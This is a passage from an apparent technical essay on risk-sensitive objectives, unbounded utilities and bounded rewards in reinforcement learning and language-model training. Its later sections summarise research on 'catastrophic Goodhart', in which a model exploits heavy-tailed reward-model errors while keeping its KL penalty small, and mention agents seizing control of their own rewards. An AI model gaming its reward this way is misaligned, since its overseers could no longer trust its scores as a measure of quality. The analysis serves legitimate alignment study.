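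value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

Here u₁ is the lowest utility, and P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities of getting at least the second and third outcomes. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that this is ordinary expected utility if r(p) = p. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements. With this r and v = 0.5, A is worth 0.500 and B 0.495, while C is worth 0.006 and D 0.010, so the person has both of the usual preferences, A over B and D over C.

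A review of Buchak's book, *Risk and Rationality*, lists two ways to defend expected utility instead. One is to redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $1 million may be worse than getting nothing from a gamble that was always likely to fail. If $1 million has a utility of 0.9 and the worse outcome has a utility of −0.2, A has a higher expected utility than B (0.900 to 0.899), and D has a higher expected utility than C (0.100 to 0.099). This is plausible for people who would feel that regret. But if we can invent a new outcome whenever someone's preferences break an axiom, the axiom no longer rules out any preferences.

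The other defence is that the preferences are irrational, since they violate independence and so expose the person to a money pump. Suppose the cautious person above holds A and will hear whether the ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, they may swap the million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. They would accept, because they value that chance at (10/11)², or 0.83, and the million at only 0.5. The offer therefore turns A into B, which they like less, so they would pay a small fee in advance to have it withdrawn. Some objectives are hard for learning agents to optimise because of a similar conflict between what an agent prefers in advance and what it would choose later.

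### Looking beyond the average

In the hallway example, the robot that went left had an equal chance of a discounted return of 9 or 1.8, while going right gave a certain 4.7. A designer who dislikes the bad result has several alternatives to the average. One is to subtract a multiple of the variance. Another is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. A third is the exponential utility, also known as the entropic risk measure:

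U(G) = (1/λ) × ln E[exp(λG)]

Negative values of λ make the agent cautious, positive values make it seek risk, and as λ approaches 0 the formula approaches the ordinary average. When returns follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean plus λ/2 times the variance.

| Objective | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| CVaR, worst half | 1.8 | 4.7 |
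| Exponential utility, λ = −0.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The variance penalty also penalizes unexpectedly high rewards. If the penalty is 0.1 times the variance, a certain reward of 1 scores 1. Adding a one-in-ten chance of another 20 raises the average to 3 but the variance to 36, so the score falls to −0.6. CVaR avoids this problem, but it ignores all outcomes outside the worst fraction.

For language models, the worst outcomes may be rare harmful answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that a limit on average harm lets many very safe answers compensate for a few terrible ones. They trained a model on CVaR with α as an adjustable input, so a developer could choose a small α for medical advice and a larger one for casual conversation. The method learns a threshold for each question and penalises answers according to how far they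 fall below it. The adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each risk level. Building α into the model's parameters also controlled its caution more reliably than stating α in the prompt. Much of the testing used a model with only 70 million parameters, but the experiments also included one with 8 billion.

An agent can also learn the whole distribution of returns in each situation, which researchers call distributional reinforcement learning. It might store 1,000 representative returns instead of one average. The designer can then use this distribution to estimate the CVaR, the variance or the chance of falling below some threshold. Estimating these numbers for a given policy is much easier than finding the policy that optimizes one of them.

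### What working backwards can still handle

Suppose an agent is meant to maximise the average of its worst half of outcomes. It first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, and then chooses between a certain 2 and an even chance of 0 or 6. Taken alone, the certain 2 scores 2 and the gamble scores 0, so an agent that works backwards from the last choice takes the 2. Its total is 2 or 12, which scores 2. If it always gambled, its total would be 0, 6, 10 or 16 with equal probability, which scores 3. Working backwards gives the wrong policy because the first reward affects which results end up in the worst half.

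Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which objectives avoid this problem in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The method works in every such task only if the objective has two properties. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not reverse their order, which is the independence axiom again. Adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse it either, because the best action must not depend on rewards the agent has already received.

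The first property, together with continuity, means that the objective ranks policies by some expected utility. The second rules out nearly every utility function. The exponential survives because

exp(λ(c + G)) = exp(λc) × exp(λG)

so the past reward c multiplies every option by the same factor. Marthe and colleagues proved that the average and the exponential utilities are the only continuous objectives that working backwards can optimise exactly, apart from equivalent ways of writing them. Storing whole distributions does not extend the list. They accept that distributional methods often work well in practice, but attribute this to benefits such as more stable learning.

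The agent can still optimise CVaR if its description of the situation includes the total reward so far. This makes the problem much larger, because the same room counts as a different situation for each total the robot might have when it enters. Discounting complicates even the exponential utility, because λ then has to change from step to step.

There is also a cheaper approximation. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use the fact that for any negative λ,

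P(G ≤ T) ≤ exp(−λT) × E[exp(λG)]

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the chance that the return is no higher than a threshold T, and working backwards can minimise it for any given λ. As λ varies, only finitely many policies are ever optimal, and there is an efficient way to compute them all. The designer can pick the one that does best on the threshold or CVaR. It may not be the best of all possible policies, but it is easy to run because it depends only on the current situation and the step.

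### Eight tries at two problems

CVaR focuses on the worst results, but developers of language models often care more about the best ones, because they can sample many answers and keep one that passes a check. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average accuracy of 50 per cent. With eight independent tries at each problem, the first model solves an average of 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6 per cent, of the problems, and the second still solves 50 per cent.

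Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is also an expected reward, if we treat the k answers as a single action that earns 1 when any of them is correct. On a single problem, whatever raises p, the chance that one answer is correct, also raises pass@k. Across several problems, pass@k and accuracy can rank models differently, because a small gain in p adds k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much to pass@k as to accuracy. With k = 8, a small gain at p = 0.1 raises pass@k about 61 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5.

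Some ordinary training algorithms, such as rejection sampling and GRPO, already do some reweighting of this kind. Davis and Recht analysed algorithms that sample a group of answers, give each one a weight and train on it accordingly. The rule for setting the weights determines which function of p the algorithm maximises. To get pass@k exactly from groups of k answers, for example, give a correct answer a weight of k if all the others are wrong, and give every other answer a weight of zero. Their formula for rejection sampling with M answers can be rearranged, apart from a constant factor, as

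pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@M/M

Rejection sampling rewards success within several tries, with the most weight on the first. GRPO, by contrast, gives as much weight to a gain when the probability of success is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

Several papers train models directly on success within k tries, known as pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) does this by transforming the rewards within each group of answers before an otherwise ordinary update. It reports that the model's answers stay more varied and that the model solves more problems as a result. With graded rewards, the corresponding objective is the expected best score among k answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces this idea to earlier work on repeated trials in simulators and proposes an estimator whose advantages average zero, to make training more stable. *POPE* (2026) tests pass@k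 training because a model trained on plain accuracy may keep improving on some problems while correct answers to others become rarer.

An update can raise pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight tries is correct, while lowering accuracy on the first try. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that all problems share the same model parameters, so an update that helps with one can harm another. For example, if an update raises the chance of solving a hard problem in one try from 0.10 to 0.11 and lowers it for an easy problem from 0.90 to 0.85, average pass@8 rises from 78.5 to 80.3 per cent, but average accuracy falls from 50 to 48 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer among the eight.

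## What goes wrong when rewards have no upper limit?

Unlike the gambles so far, the St Petersburg game has no finite average payoff. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/2ⁿ |
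| Prize | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 | … | $2ⁿ |
| Probability × prize | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | … | $1 |

Each of the infinitely many possible results adds $1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite. A player who maximises expected winnings would pay any price for one game, even though the prize is $4 or less three times out of four. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a version of this problem in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

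No casino could pay the larger prizes. If the prize stops growing at 2²⁰ dollars, just over a million, the average prize is only $21, and if it stops at 2⁴⁰ dollars, about a trillion, the average is $41. But a player who dismisses the game for this reason has to be certain that the offer is false, because, as the philosophers Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out, an option with any chance, however small, of leading to the real game also has an infinite average.

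Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered with the logarithm. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm, the sum is finite:

½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

The game is then worth as much as a guaranteed $4. (Bernoulli took the logarithm of the player's total wealth, so a richer player would pay more.) Gabriel Cramer had suggested the square root ten years earlier, in 1728, which makes the game worth about $5.83.

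Both repairs fail if the prizes grow fast enough, as the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934. Logarithmic utility fails when the prizes are e to the power 2ⁿ dollars. The first five are about $7, $55, $3,000, $9 million and $79 trillion. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so every result adds 1 to the average utility, just as it added $1 to the average prize before. The same method works against any utility function without an upper limit, because for every n some prize has a finite utility of at least 2ⁿ. If utility has an upper limit, such prizes eventually run out, and the average utility cannot exceed that limit.

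### Games that the average cannot rank

Some philosophers accept that the St. Petersburg game is worth more than any finite price. Hájek and Harris Nover argue that the game is worth 10 units of utility if it is called off after ten tosses and 11 if it is called off after eleven, and that the full game is better than all of these shortened versions. But an infinite average causes problems even for someone who accepts this conclusion.

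The philosopher Mark Colyvan compares the St Petersburg game with a "Petrograd" game that always pays $1 more. Petrograd is obviously better, but both games have the same infinite expected value. Colyvan solves this by averaging the difference between their payoffs, which is $1. This does not always work. Suppose one game gives the player a free St Petersburg ticket if the first head comes on toss two, and another gives the ticket only if it comes on toss three. The first game is better because it is twice as likely to give the ticket, but the average difference is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

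*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a player choosing between two independent St Petersburg tickets. Whatever the second ticket pays, the player would rather have the first one, still unplayed, because any actual prize is finite and the unplayed ticket's expected prize is infinite. But the tickets are identical, so neither can be better. A player who follows this preference will trade any winnings for a new ticket, then trade the winnings from that ticket for another.

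In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, the average is not even infinite. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

If we add the same terms in a different order, taking two negative terms after each positive one, the total is half as large, about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. We have no reason to prefer one order over another. Nover and Hájek imagine the payouts written on a stack of cards that somebody drops and picks up in a different order, which surely cannot change what the game is worth. Adding a dollar to every payout makes the game better, but the new game has no well-defined average either.

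### Do the axioms require a ceiling?

The decision theorist Leonard Savage published axioms in 1954 for deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences. Peter Fishburn later proved that these axioms imply bounded utility. Under one of them, roughly, someone who prefers a gamble A to every possible outcome of a gamble B must like A at least as much as B.

The St Petersburg game, with prizes in utility, shows why Savage's axiom rules out unlimited utilities. Raising the prize for a head on the first toss from 2 to 4 must make the game better, since it then pays more half the time and never pays less. But the original game is better than any single prize in the improved one, because every prize is finite. By the axiom, the original is at least as good as the improved game, which is a contradiction.

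A utility equal to the number of dollars has no upper limit, yet it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore seems mistaken in saying that the axioms require an upper limit because continuity excludes prizes of infinite value. Excluding infinite prizes does not limit how large finite ones can be. Problems arise when we extend the theory to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

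Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proved several results of this kind that do not assume preferences come from averaging numbers. One of them concerns an agent for whom outcomes can be both unboundedly good and unboundedly bad. In terms of utilities, it uses this gamble:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | −2 | 7 | −14 | 31 | … |

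Each outcome is twice as likely as the next, so if we pair the 1 with the −2, the 7 with the −14, and so on, every pair averages 0. A gamble between things that are all worth 0 should be worth 0. But if we leave the 1 on its own and pair the −2 with the 7, the −14 with the 31, and so on, every pair averages 1, so the same gamble should be worth 1. If utility is unbounded only for good outcomes, the agent can avoid a contradiction by treating all infinitely good gambles as equal, but then a 50% chance of a St Petersburg ticket is worth as much as the ticket.

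The philosopher Vann McGee turned the problem into a sure loss, in an argument that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines. A simple version uses the same coin, tossed until it lands heads:

| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first head is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 |
| 2 | 4 if the first head is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 |
| 3 | 10 if the first head is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 |

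The series continues in the same way. Each bet has a positive expected value, starting with ¼ × 3 − ½ × 1 = ¼ for the first. But an agent that accepts every bet always loses 1. If the first head comes on toss 3, for example, it wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. The stakes more than double each time, so a ceiling on utility would end the series. McGee conceded that nobody can make infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that.

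One can also object to the gambles rather than to unbounded utilities. In the discussion of Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a commenter argues that utilities can be unbounded as long as extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example in which each planet in the universe is worth 1 and there are exactly n planets with probability 1/2ⁿ. There is no limit to how good the universe could be, but its expected value is only 2. Another reader replies that this requires very strange beliefs, in which large things are improbable simply because they are large.

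An agent that considers every possibility can use a universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. This prior gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, favoring those with shorter programs. Each extra bit of program roughly halves the probability. But a short program can describe an enormous number, and adding a few bits can make that number far larger, so unbounded utilities can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that under such a prior, a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

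A later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), covers agents that act over time. If utility is computable, unbounded and depends only on what the agent perceives, as the return of a learning agent does, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. De Blanc mentions several solutions, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute, but thinks a bounded utility may be the simplest. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also averages over all computable environments, so the limit they place on rewards helps avoid this problem.

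An upper limit on rewards keeps their expected value finite but does not guarantee a best policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t for pressing a button at step t and nothing if it never presses. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but an agent that always waits earns nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar case to show why utility must also be continuous, which rules out a sudden drop like the one here, where the reward approaches 1 as the wait grows but is zero if the agent waits forever.

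### Small chances of enormous rewards

Even without gambles whose expected reward is infinite, an agent that maximises an unbounded expected reward will give up any certain reward for a tiny chance of a large enough one. If the certain reward is v and the chance is ε, the agent will take the gamble for any prize larger than v/ε.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) compares two ways to donate $2,000. One charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies an exotic form of matter that might support a vast number of blissful lives in the far future. Even if the donation has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference, the research has the higher expected value if more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives are at stake and all lives count equally. Wilkinson calls the general principle fanaticism and defends it.

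He gives little weight to the intuition against fanaticism because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. This weakens the intuition, but it does not show that the research is a better use of the money. The main argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are worse.

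Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the choice with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 10²¹.

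It seems wrong to refuse any one of these trades, but also wrong to accept them all. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must have one of three implications: it is right to accept arbitrarily long odds for a large enough prize, it is sometimes right to refuse a tiny extra risk however much better the prize becomes, or A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

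An agent whose utility has an upper limit eventually refuses the trades. Suppose y years of life have a utility of y/(y + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent then takes six trades, which give it a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years. It refuses the seventh, and would do so however many years the devil offered at the same odds.

Near the ceiling, the agent becomes almost indifferent to large stakes. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, option A gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional years, and A is better.

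If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, the importance of helping people now also depends on how much good has already happened elsewhere, whether in remote galaxies or in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines Beckstead and Thomas's version of this problem together with a related argument of Wilkinson's. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, adapts the Egyptian version from Derek Parfit and defends it against objections from Russell and others. Even with a ceiling, long shots can still have the higher expected utility. Suppose that a utopia has an excellent recorded history, with a small chance that the records are fake. If the records are true, the world is already near its ceiling, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An act that helps only a few people, and only if the records are fake, could therefore have higher expected utility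 than one that helps everyone if the records are true.

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested instead ignoring any probability below about 1 in 10,000. But every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, and we cannot ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better rule, which sets aside the best and worst extremes of each gamble, up to some threshold probability, except to break ties. Under that rule, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

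Accepting the long odds also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, unless one gives up even more basic principles, it leads to gambles that are better than every one of their own outcomes, as with the St Petersburg tickets. It also makes any chance of an infinite reward better than every finite one. The philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a middle way, which a *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes as permissivism. On this view, an agent with incomplete preferences can take or decline the long shot without making a mistake. That may be the most comfortable position for a person, but the designer of a learning agent still has to decide whether the agent will take the long shot.

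### Learning from samples

A learning agent estimates averages from the rewards it receives, so rare, enormous rewards cause practical problems as well as philosophical ones. In the St Petersburg game, the typical average winnings per game rise by about $1 each time the number of games doubles, and never level off. After 2²⁰ games, about a million, the average is usually a little over $20. But there is about a 12 per cent chance that at least one game has paid 2²⁴ dollars or more, which alone would add at least $16 to the average.

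Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when two draws from a heavy-tailed distribution have a large sum, the most likely reason is that one draw was extreme, not that both were fairly large. An average of many draws can also depend on a single draw.

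Some heavy-tailed rewards do have a finite mean, and the sample average then converges to it. How long this takes depends on the tail:

| Distribution of rewards | Samples needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|
| Finite variance | 4 times as many |
| P(X > x) = x^(−1.5) | 8 times as many |
| P(X > x) = x^(−1.1) | About 2,000 times as many |
| Cauchy distribution, which has no mean | No number is enough |

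The average of a million Cauchy draws varies exactly as much as a single draw. The Pasadena game is an intermediate case. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran showed that if the number of plays is fixed in advance and large enough, the average payout will very probably be close to ln 2. But the average still swings widely from time to time, so a player who can choose when to stop is almost certain to reach any profit they like, whatever each play costs.

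An agent can also seek out the extreme rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict human ratings and then train a language model to score highly on it. The score U is the true quality V plus an error X. To stop the language model from exploiting the errors, developers usually subtract a penalty based on its KL divergence from the original model:

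E[U] − β × KL(new model, original model)

Kwa and colleagues proved that this may not work if the errors are heavy-tailed. Take a threshold t that the original model's score exceeds with a tiny probability q. A new model could behave in the same way except that it exceeds t with probability c/t. This raises the average score by about c or more, since c/t of the answers now score above t, and the KL divergence is approximately

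(c/t) × ln(c/(t × q))

With c = 10, the cost depends on how quickly q shrinks as t grows:

| Threshold t | KL if q = t⁻³ (heavy tail) | KL if q = e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the same improvement in the average always incurs a penalty of about 10. With the heavy tail, the penalty falls towards zero. At a threshold of a million, only one answer in 100,000 gets a huge score and the rest are practically unchanged, so the penalty is very small. If the huge scores come from errors and true quality has a light tail, the new model is no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

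Weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but unbounded. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. For random strings of text, it was less clear that the larger model's scores had light tails. A search for strings that this model overrated found none worth exploiting, since using the best one for 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a later reward model could have heavier tails. The theorem shows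 that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them.

A bounded reward prevents this failure, but the limit can introduce another error. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, which may do little harm when the score only approximates what they want. In share trading, however, profit is the actual goal, and profits are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the designer clips them, the agent has no incentive to avoid making a very large loss even larger.

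## What do bounded rewards guarantee about expected value?

If every reward lies between two fixed numbers, the average does too. Suppose rewards never fall below m or rise above M. Changing every outcome to M could only raise the average, and changing every outcome to m could only lower it, so

m ≤ E[r] ≤ M

With bounded rewards, every gamble has a definite average, so we can compare any two. This rules out the infinite average of the St Petersburg game. It also rules out the Pasadena game, whose average depends on the order in which its terms are added, because the order can matter only when the sizes of the terms add up to infinity.

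### Limits on the total

A limit on each reward does not limit the return. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite total unless later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, the largest possible return S is 1 for the first step plus γ times the same sum again:

S = 1 + γS, so S = 1/(1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the return of any run is between 0 and 20, and so is the expected return of any policy. Rewards after the first 90 steps add at most 0.95⁹⁰ × 20, or about 0.2, to the return. Comparing two policies on their first 90 steps alone therefore misjudges the difference in their expected returns by at most 0.2.

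Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and write that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 20 steps ahead. This is a rule of thumb, since 36 per cent of the largest possible return comes after step 20. They object to a fixed horizon because, whatever its length, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

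Legg and Hutter consider giving the reward at step i a weight of 1/i² instead. These weights also have a finite sum, about 1.64, but the horizon grows with the agent's age. At step k, about half of the remaining weight falls within the next k steps. They compare this to people, who seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived.

In the end they choose a simpler option and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which they call reward-summable. The expected total is then at most 1 without discounting, so nobody has to pick γ.

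Whoever designs the environment must still decide how much to reward early successes relative to late ones. An endless series of chess games cannot give a reward of 1 for every win, but it can give 1/2 for winning the first game, 1/4 for winning the second, and so on. No environment of this kind can give a reward of at least 0.1 more than ten times.

Legg and Hutter also answer the objection that the real universe need not conform to such a limit. They reply that the universe contains no rewards, only states that something interprets as good or bad for the agent. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret these states, and the limit would be part of that system. They keep the goal system outside the agent because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

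### When the average is close to the maximum

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a policy averages 0.99. Its average shortfall from the maximum is 0.01. Every outcome of 0.5 or lower has a shortfall of at least 0.5, so if such outcomes have probability p, they alone contribute at least 0.5p to the average shortfall. Then

0.5p ≤ 0.01, so p ≤ 0.02

At most 2 per cent of outcomes can be 0.5 or lower. The variance also has a limit. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so E[r²] is at most E[r], and

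variance = E[r²] − E[r]² ≤ 0.99 − 0.99² = 0.0099

A reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise has exactly this variance. The same two calculations for other averages show how quickly the information fades away from the ceiling:

| Average reward | Largest possible share of outcomes at 0.5 or lower | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.30 |
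| 0.99 | 2% | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.03 |

An average near the ceiling therefore gives some of the protection against bad outcomes that the cautious objectives discussed earlier provide. If the ceiling is 1 and the average is 0.99, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes must average at least 0.8, because their shortfalls can lower the overall average by at most 0.01. Without a ceiling, an average of 0.99 gives no such guarantee, since a policy that earns 99,000 once in 100,000 runs and nothing otherwise has the same average.

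These limits apply to the reward, not to the damage that a low reward can represent. An agent with a high average can still score 0 in one run out of a hundred. If a delivery robot scores 0 both for delivering a parcel late and for injuring a pedestrian, the designer cannot tell from the average which of them is happening.

### How many samples does a learner need?

When rewards have heavy tails, a single draw can dominate the sample average. Bounded rewards prevent this, and for independent draws, Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality limits the probability that the sample average differs from the expected value by more than a given amount. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) lists the inequality among the tools for analysing how well a language model's training carries over to new conditions.

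The derivation starts from a fact about any reward r between 0 and 1 with mean μ. For every number λ,

E[exp(λ(r − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²/8)

With n independent rewards, these factors multiply, giving at most exp(nλ²/8). Let q be the probability that the sample average is too high by ε or more. In those cases the product is at least exp(λnε), so q × exp(λnε) cannot exceed exp(nλ²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε gives the tightest limit on q, which is exp(−2nε²). The same limit applies to an average that is too low, so

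P(the sample average is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To estimate a mean within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, we set both ε and the right-hand side to 0.05. Then n must be at least ln 40/0.005, which rounds up to 738. That many samples is enough for every distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, so the learner needn't know which one it faces, but it can be more than necessary. For rewards of 1 and 0 with equal probability, which have the largest possible variance, about 385 samples would be enough.

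Estimating an expected reward to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes 18,445 samples. At the same confidence level, the 16 answers per question in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero guarantee only that the success rate is within 0.34 of the true probability. The number of samples needed per option grows slowly with the number of options. To have all of 1,000 estimates within 0.05 at once, a learner needs 2,120 samples of each option, less than three times as many as for one option alone.

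### How far can a small change of policy move the average?

The other guarantee concerns training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Pinsker's inequality says that if the KL divergence between two policies is D, then no set of answers can differ in probability between them by more than √(D/2). To raise an average reward, training has to move probability from low-reward answers to high-reward ones. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving a given amount of probability raises the average by at most that amount. So

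change in expected reward ≤ √(D/2)

With D = 0.02, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1. *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning without rewards, applies Pinsker's inequality to changes in a model's average score. Its limit is twice as large, which is correct for scores from −1 to 1.

A second route to the same number needs less than a bounded reward. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the limit on the gain is

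D/λ + λσ²/2, for any positive λ

where σ describes how thin the tails of the reward are under the starting policy. Any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2, by the fact used for Hoeffding's inequality. With D = 0.02, the best choice of λ is 0.4, and the limit is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. An unbounded reward can also qualify, provided that its tails are as thin as a normal distribution's.

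If scores lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0003 can raise the average score by at most 0.012. For the kind of heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, the same divergence could raise it by 10.

For a model that answers correctly half the time, the limit is nearly exact, since going from 50 to 60 per cent takes a divergence of at least 0.0201. The limit is too loose when the starting accuracy is far from 50 per cent. A model that is right 1 per cent of the time can reach only about 3.6 per cent at a divergence of 0.02. The same calculation applies to any yes-or-no property of an answer, even one that nobody rewards or has built a detector for. If 1 per cent of the original model's answers are harmful, at most about 3.6 per cent of the new model's answers are harmful at that divergence.

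But 0.02 is a very small divergence for a whole answer. The divergence adds up over the tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), so a total of 0.02 over a 1,000-token answer averages only 0.00002 per token. Once the total reaches 2, the limit on the change is 1, and the inequality no longer rules out any possible change.

### Clipping is not rescaling

Designers can bring a reward into a fixed range by dividing it or by cutting off the extremes. The results are very different. Take a choice between a certain reward of 1 and a 30 per cent chance of 10:

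| Treatment | Certain reward | 30 per cent chance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | Chance |
| Divide by 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Chance |
| Clip at 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Certain |

Dividing rewards by 10 preserves every ranking, as it does for utilities. Clipping them at 1 makes a reward of 10 count the same as a reward of 1, which replaces the designer's goal with a more cautious one. A smooth curve can also do this. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns 0, 1 and 10 into 0.5, 0.73 and almost 1, so the certain reward of 1 is worth more (0.73) than the chance of 10 (0.65).

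Dividing by a constant can fit a reward with a ceiling of 10 under a lower ceiling, but it can't fit an unbounded reward into a finite range. A designer who wants a ceiling on an unbounded reward has to change some of the preferences it expresses, and should know which ones.

Dividing the rewards by 10 can still affect training. If the objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence, the penalty becomes ten times as large relative to the reward unless the designer also divides β by 10. Dividing also doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, because although the rewards now fit between 0 and 1, the differences the learner has to detect are ten times smaller too.

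Clipping Atari scores goes back to DeepMind's first agents for these games, in 2013. Scores vary widely from game to game, and clipping let the researchers use the same learning rate for all of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earns 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but the agent received the same reward for each.

### Bounded rewards for language models

Training on questions with checkable answers avoids the problem, because the reward has a natural range. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses the usual reward of 1 or 0 for correctness and drops the length penalty that its baseline algorithm originally included. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) starts with a reward of 1 or −1 and adjusts it with a bonus for useful exploration. It then clips the result to between −3 and 3, so the bonus cannot make one answer count for more than three times the usual amount.

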